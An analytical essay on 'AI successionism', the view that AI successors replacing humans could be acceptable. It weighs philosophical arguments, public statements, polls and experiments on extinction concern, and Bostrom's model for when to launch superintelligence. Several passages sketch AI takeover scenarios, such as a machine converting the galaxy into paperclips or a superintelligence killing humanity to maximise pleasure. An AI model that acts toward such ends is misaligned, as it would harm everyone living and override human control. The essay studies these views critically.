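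Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors would be conscious, and that their future would be as good as ours if they were conscious and worth nothing otherwise. On the total view, the expected loss to the long-term future from replacement would then be half the loss from an asteroid that left Earth empty for good. Barnett thinks that having preferences may be enough for moral status, which would make the expected loss smaller. His critic asked whether a thermostat has preferences, or a plant that grows towards the light. Barnett replied that economic pressure will make AIs far more like persons than either of those, but this doesn't settle whether preferences matter morally without consciousness.

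Conscious successors could still have miserable lives or worthless aims. In one of two stories Alexander tells, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that we couldn't understand, and remember humans fondly. In the other, a machine that feels nothing turns the galaxy into paperclips. It studies physics because physics helps it make paperclips, but it has no use for music. Alexander expects something in between, which he says he could regard as catastrophic or basically fine depending on the details. For instance, he would be more willing to accept successors who were distinct individuals than a single mind with many parts.

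Barnett's critics argued that AIs would probably share fewer of our values than the next human generation will, because children share our genes and culture. Barnett answered that human data and training will shape the AIs people actually build. This is close to the dispute between Hanson and Carlsmith about how similar AIs will be to us. Neither side offered much evidence about what AIs will value once they no longer depend on us.

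Some people hope that more intelligent beings would discover better values by themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks writes that this hope depends on there being moral truths that reasoning can discover, and on humans benefiting if AIs acted on them. He considers the case for such truths too uncertain "to stake the future of humanity on".

Even if reasoning can discover moral truths, AIs acting on them might be bad for humans. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a superintelligence that correctly concludes that only pleasure matters and acts on this. It would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so it would kill us all.

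Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the AI leaves a small part of the universe to humans. The AI would still have a hundred billion galaxies for producing pleasure, so leaving humans a single galaxy would reduce that pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. Barnett compares an AI civilization with a human one, but a future with both might contain nearly everything good about an all-AI one without anyone having to die. So even someone who is certain that AIs would have wonderful lives has very little reason to accept human extinction in exchange.

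### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Barnett suspects that many people value the species the way a nationalist values a nation, above the individuals who belong to it. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they sound arbitrary.

One critic said he valued a human civilization more than an AI civilization that had killed everyone. Another argued that we have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something to the next ones, so we have no right to give their influence away to machines. Critics also pointed out that Barnett, too, has to decide what matters morally, since he counts beings with experiences or preferences and leaves out rocks. Barnett agreed that no moral view is objectively more reasonable than another, but said his criterion follows a long utilitarian tradition.

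Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, have hopes and dreams, and have better technology than ours. He thinks that if we found a way to defeat them, we should use it. Similarly, he thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He bases this on the rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force.

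His example explains how people can justifiably resist replacement without believing that human lives are worth more than other lives. It supports Vera's objection to the company less well, because in her case nobody dies early and the machines take over a planet that is already empty. She would need another kind of reason, such as the value of humanity itself or people's wish for later humans to continue their projects.

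Barnett thinks most people care much less about the species than about themselves and their families. He imagines two outcomes. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the first, even though it ends in human extinction.

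They probably would, but the example changes too many things at once. It shows that people wouldn't make an enormous sacrifice to preserve the species, though they might still make a small one. A fairer test would give everyone the same 100 good years in both cases and change only who comes afterwards. Anyone who then preferred humans to aliens would care somewhat about the species, or at least about having successors who resemble us.

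### What people have said in public

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea of AIs succeeding humanity has gradually gained support in recent years. The computer scientist Richard Sutton said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In the same article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accused people with such views of "playing dice with humanity's future" and said this should be a crime.

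Supporters of the idea are often called "AI successionists". Dan Faggella, one of the best known, told an audience in New York that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity might not be the best carrier for it. If AI could spread it much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, the writer David Shapiro (2026) summarizes Faggella's view as a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar and now disagrees, though he still finds the arguments compelling. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Faggella explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, so his view doesn't imply indifference to how people die.

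Other statements are harder to interpret. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to the bootloader. Torres (2026) says in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took him to mean that machines should replace us. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and read it as a sign that Musk was ready for this to happen. Alexander's essay quotes a report that in 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and that Musk answered that he was "pro-human".

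OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the same metaphor. In a 2017 blog post, he guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". But on 1 May 2026 he said that OpenAI wants to build tools that help people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, thinks he was trying to reassure people after a wave of layoffs. If so, Altman may have meant replacing people in their jobs rather than replacing the human species.

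Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's best case would mean human extinction. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love a future in which people upload their brains to the cloud, and told the same magazine in 2026 that winning means "people crazy uplevel". Whether uploading would be extinction depends on which column of the table we use, and the 2026 remark is too vague to classify.

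Alexander doubts that merging with AI would work. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects the same to happen to a person merged with an AI, who would still be behind the machines, though slightly less far behind than everyone else.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the word "successionism" because it draws attention away from people who reject AI successors but want to become digital beings themselves. Torres says these people want the new beings to be "extensions of us". They would disagree with Faggella about who should inherit the future, but Torres thinks both projects would end with our biological species gone.

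Others neither welcome AI control nor expect to avoid it. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told her that he saw no alternative to a superintelligence ruling humanity permanently, and hoped it would be benevolent. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Humans would still exist in such a world, so his remark doesn't endorse extinction, though it resembles the four-step reasoning in treating a forecast as a reason for resignation.

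On the other side, former congressman Brad Carson says in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why belief in AI successors might appeal to people close to AI development. Someone who thinks the technology she works on could end humanity is under pressure to see her work as good, and believing that AI would be a worthy successor lets her see herself as a hero. This could help explain who holds the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Opponents can have motives too, such as wanting to keep their own place in the world. Statements by famous people also can't show how common a view is, because journalists have good reason to report the most startling ones.

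### How the successor argument appears in debate

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a larger set of conversations, covering almost every episode of the Lex Fridman interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used AI models to extract arguments about AI and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, including those of guests who had never met, and looked for where the arguments conflicted.

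Most of the basic disagreements were about what causes what (40%) or what will happen (26%). Only 11% were about what is good or bad. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

Succession came up on both sides of this debate. Six guests argued that AI will make humans obsolete and become the dominant species, which was the most common pessimistic argument. Four argued more hopefully that machines could carry life from Earth and a human legacy to other planets even if biological humans died. Two others used almost the same facts, that machines can repair themselves and survive in space while humans are fragile, but the researchers classed their arguments as pessimistic. People can therefore agree about what will happen and still disagree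 about whether to welcome it, so better forecasts might settle less of the disagreement about succession than of the rest of the debate.

The host chose the speakers, many of whom are well-known scientists or entrepreneurs, and only a few people made most of the arguments about succession, so the numbers don't measure how common such views are among AI researchers or the public. The models also had to infer about 42% of the value judgments in the arguments they extracted because guests left them unstated, so the study could miss disagreements about whether humans should have successors at all. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is some evidence that the models summarized the guests fairly. But the reviewers were checking only what guests said, not how guests would have answered if the host had asked whether a future of machines would still be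 a human one.

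## Whether expecting extinction lowers concern about AI risk

The four-step reasoning implies that people who expect humans to disappear anyway will see little urgency in AI risk. "Concern" is too vague for testing this, because it can mean how likely someone thinks extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how urgently they want people to act.

Suppose three people decline to sign a petition for stricter AI safety rules. Nadia thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. Omar thinks it probably will, but he regards a world without humans as the normal course of things. Priya also thinks it probably will and is horrified by the idea, but she is a fatalist who believes nothing people do will prevent it. A pollster who counted signatures would call all three unconcerned, though only Omar accepts the four-step reasoning.

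Roughly,

value of a safeguard = (how much it lowers the chance of extinction) × (how bad extinction would be).

Nadia thinks the chance of extinction is so small that the safeguard could hardly lower it. Omar thinks extinction would not be very bad, and Priya thinks the safeguard would not lower the chance of extinction at all.

### How a higher risk could weaken the case for prevention

Expecting extinction might also reduce urgency among people who think it would be terrible and preventable. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who expect extinction become more impatient and therefore invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction.

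Their model starts with a person who cares only about herself. Let M be the yearly chance that humans go extinct, and m the yearly chance that she dies of something else. The probability that she will be alive to enjoy a benefit t years from now is

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t.

A person who may not live to receive a future benefit values it less today, which economists call discounting. A risk of human extinction makes her as impatient as an equal risk of only her own death, since she dies in either case.

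Now suppose she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and that births exactly replace deaths in her family. If she dies, a descendant will enjoy the benefit instead, so her own mortality no longer makes her impatient. Extinction still does, because it would leave no descendants. The value of the future to her is

V = u₀ + (1 − M)u₁ + (1 − M)²u₂ + …,

where u₀ is the wellbeing her family gets from what it consumes this year, u₁ is the same for next year, and so on.

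Suppose a city can spend 80 on a sea wall that will bring a benefit worth 100 in fifty years. If people put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, the benefit is worth about 95 to them today, and they build the wall. If they put the risk at 1% a year, the benefit is worth only about 61, and they don't.

The result depends on assuming that the yearly risk is constant and that people have no other reason to be impatient. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and economic models that use about 5%. If the city already discounts by 5% a year, the wall is worth about 7 at the lower extinction risk and 5 at the higher one, so the city would not build it in either case. Beliefs about extinction may therefore make little difference to people who are impatient for other reasons.

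In this model, believing that humans will eventually go extinct does not by itself make anyone more impatient. Growiec and Prettner also consider a person who knows the exact date of extinction. Until then, she discounts only for the chance of her own death, however near or far the date is. Someone who is sure that humans will last another billion years and then vanish has no extra reason to neglect the next century. Only a risk of extinction in the near term makes people more impatient, and we can infer almost nothing about the size of that risk from the fact that humans will eventually go extinct.

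### Safeguards that reduce the risk itself

Unlike a sea wall, some measures could lower the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception to the paradox when people believe a measure would do this, because they could then approve it and become more patient at the same time. This exception covers every safeguard against extinction that people expect to work, so we need to calculate what such safeguards are worth.

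Suppose each year of human existence has a value of 1. If the yearly risk of extinction stays at M, humans can expect to last 1/M more years, which is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% and 100 years at a risk of 1%. The table shows how many expected years different safeguards would add.

| Safeguard | If the risk is 0.1% this year | If the risk is 1% this year |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the yearly risk forever | 1,000 years | 100 years |
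| Removes this year's risk, and later years are just as dangerous | 1 year | 1 year |
| Removes this year's risk, and later years have a risk of 0.1% | 1 year | 10 years |

The paradox that a higher risk makes prevention less valuable holds for the safeguard that halves the risk forever, because a more dangerous world has a shorter future to extend. If the safeguard removes the risk for only one year and the danger then continues, it is equally valuable at either level of risk. Removing a 1% risk is ten times as likely to save humanity as removing a 0.1% risk, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long. When the danger is temporary, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

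A person who thinks of advanced AI as one dangerous transition therefore has more reason to act when she thinks the risk is higher. Someone who cares only about her own life does too. If her chance of dying from other causes is 2.5% a year, removing this year's extinction risk adds about two weeks to her life expectancy when the risk is 0.1%, and more than three months when it is 1%.

Growiec and Prettner did not test whether real people become more impatient when they learn about extinction risks. They observe that politicians mostly behave as if the risk were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by expecting extinction can't explain much of the present neglect of the risk.

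### How many people expect extinction from AI

Polls give some evidence of how expecting extinction relates to prioritizing AI as an issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% said that humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

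By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to prioritize AI, and no less likely. The poll doesn't support the title's claim that voters "don't care", because it doesn't distinguish a voter who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, from one who never thought about it.

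In another poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk is, surveying them online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The poll also found that 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. These results suggest that people can want action without expecting extinction. Only 37% saw a significant risk or worse, so at least 11% of respondents wanted a pause without thinking the risk was that high.

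The poll took place while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the news, which may have raised the numbers. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also cautions against treating majority opinion as a guide to whether AI will cause extinction.

Survey results differ again when the question is about concern. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) reported that the share who were concerned had risen since March of that year. The later increase was mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of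 conservatives had barely moved, from 45% to 44%.

When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI alone in 2023. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about the narrower risk should also be concerned about the broader one. Either naming AI brings the danger to mind, or opinion changed between the surveys. Far more people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%).

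In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 73% may be so much higher than Jain's 27% because something can threaten human survival without being likely to end it.

People can support safety rules without wanting to end AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. They preferred to slow it down, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and many hoped for medical discoveries.

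### Whether talk of extinction numbs people or distracts them

If expecting extinction made people give up, warnings about it might reduce concern. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effects of such warnings in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

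Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

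The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, whereas numbing would have lowered the ratings. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential threats also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read them thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the drop, and participants considered immediate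 harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

Ratings are a weak test for distraction, however, because a participant can rate one danger higher without rating another lower. But a government that funds research on extinction may have less money for research on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

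Critics who think warnings about extinction distract from AI's current harms often argue that the warnings make AI sound powerful and so attract investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds that investment may instead have led to the warnings, because ChatGPT's success drew money into AI and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract investment, that would not show that anyone paid less attention to current harms.

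The experiments also measured beliefs right after participants read a few headlines, so they can't show whether years of hearing that AI may end humanity would make people more active or more resigned.

### Fatalism and an experiment worth running

None of these polls and experiments distinguishes Omar from Priya. Many of Jain's voters could be fatalists who think extinction is likely and see no point in making AI a priority, but others could think the danger is decades away or that politicians would handle it badly. Coleman and colleagues' 2022 survey gives some evidence against widespread fatalism, since 92% of its American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But that question covered every cause of extinction, and a person may think we could deflect an asteroid and still see no way to restrain AI companies.

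The distinction affects how to persuade people to act. Priya might sign the petition if she saw evidence that safety rules work. Growiec and Prettner similarly speculate that only confidence in a particular measure, such as a pause or a line of safety research, could overcome the impatience in their model. Such evidence would not persuade Omar, who needs a reason to think extinction would be a loss.

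These studies also did not test whether seeing human absence as natural lowers concern about AI. An experiment could test this by telling all participants that humans have existed for about 300,000 years and will probably be gone within a billion, then varying only the passage that follows. One group would read that human absence is the planet's normal state and human presence a brief interruption. Another would read a passage of equal length about how scientists date fossils.

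The researchers would ask participants how likely extinction from AI is this century, how bad it would be, how much people could do to prevent it, and how they would divide a fixed budget among AI safety and several other causes. If the four-step reasoning affects people as described, the first group should rate extinction as less bad and give less to AI safety, without changing its estimate of the risk. If that group instead grew more doubtful that people could prevent extinction, the passage would have made them fatalistic. A fixed budget would also avoid the problem with ratings, since giving more to one cause would leave less for the others.

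Half of each group could also read that a proposed safety measure would halve the risk. This should lead fatalists to give more, but not people who think human absence is normal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar method with AI experts, randomly assigning them to read one of four passages. These included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention extinction.

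One short passage would probably have a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group. They should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, because an attitude that lasts only as long as the survey would hardly affect politics.

### Urgency without the distant future

Even if the experiment found that Omar's attitude is common, the attitude would not justify ignoring the risk. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to

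0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths,

roughly the population of Germany. The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, so people who hold equivalence views or person-affecting views can accept it. It also works for someone who thinks that a world without humans would be perfectly normal, provided she thinks that killing people is bad.

The 80 million measures the size of the danger. The case for any particular safeguard also depends on how much it would lower the risk and what it would cost. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9%, for example, would save 8 million lives in expectation.

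Because all 8 billion people will die anyway, we can count years of life lost instead of deaths. If people have 40 years left on average, a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 0.4 years per person, or almost five months, which is large for a risk that many people would call small.

### Bostrom's argument from ordinary death

Counting years of life can also favour taking a large risk with AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical causes. Superintelligence might cure these diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks her life for nothing, because "the baseline is not safe".

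His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the medical promise. If superintelligence would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold falls to 33%.

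Bostrom also asks how long people should wait to launch superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk that it kills everyone is 50% today and falls by a twentieth of its value each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so their deaths offset only about 1.25 points of the gain, and waiting is worthwhile at first. After almost nine years, the risk is down to 32%, and another year of waiting would on average lose slightly more lives than it saved. In this model people should then launch, even though there is still almost a one in three chance that everyone dies. If the risk had started at 20%, they should have launched at once.

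Bostrom argues that valuing the near future more than the distant future usually favours waiting, while expecting much better lives after the launch favours hurrying. He adds that old and sick people gain more from an early launch than young and healthy ones. He also thinks safety research would advance fastest once researchers had the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes.

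### Two baselines for the same decision

Barnett's case against a ten-year pause also counted the deaths of people now alive, and Bostrom's argument centres on the same baseline. He compares launching superintelligence with a world in which nobody builds it and each person now alive dies after about 40 years. Their descendants would live on in that world, but the model gives weight only to those already born. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 50% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of half of humanity, although only the first could end the species.

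His critics start from the same world without superintelligence but count the generations who would live in it. Waiting then seems to do much less harm, because later generations replace people who die of old age, and the only irreplaceable loss would come from the small chance that humanity ends for some other reason during the wait. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and the long future after a successful launch matters far more than the years before it. As before, the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year.

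| | Counting only people now alive | Counting humanity's long future |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly danger while waiting | 2.5% chance that each person dies | 0.1% chance that humanity ends |
| Best time to launch | After about 9 years | After about 64 years |
| Risk of extinction at launch | 32% | 2% |

The two columns use the same facts and differ only in whose lives are counted. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people should accept even more risk.

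Neither side treats a future without humans as the normal course of things. Bostrom's argument depends on the opposite of the four-step reasoning. If the date of death didn't matter because everyone dies eventually, 1,400 more years of life would be no better than 40, and he would have no reason to accept any risk to gain the extra years.

### Replies to Bostrom

Many readers objected that people alive today care about more than how long they themselves live. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another wrote that under the model, extinction doesn't matter as long as everyone alive spends their remaining days happily, and that this is far from how people make decisions. This objection works even on a person-affecting view, because the preferences belong to people who already exist.

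Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future generations. Critics countered with climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years, while a defender cited falling birth rates as a sign that people care little about posterity. Birth rates are weak evidence, since someone can choose not to have children and still want humanity to continue.

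Other commenters thought the model left out outcomes worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If the chance of this is 10%, and such a life would be as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, the acceptable risk of extinction in the simplest model falls from 97% to 77%. That is still very high, so the chance of servitude would have to be larger, or the servitude worse, for this objection alone to overturn the conclusion.

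Research on ageing might save many of the same lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone launching superintelligence for 50 years. One commenter complained that Bostrom treated this possibility as a side issue instead of estimating its probability, although the argument for haste depends on it.

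In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's decision to leave future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and postpone the analysis that includes them. Bostrom writes in his note introducing the online version that this work might never get done. Haggstrom worries that people who run AI companies will use the published analysis to justify rushing, regardless of its caveats.

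He also thinks the calculation ignores consent. A patient can refuse risky surgery, but people who launched superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. There is no sign of such a majority even in the United States. The Politico poll found more people there in favour of a pause than of carrying on, and respondents were not asked to accept a one in three chance of dying in return for a much longer life.
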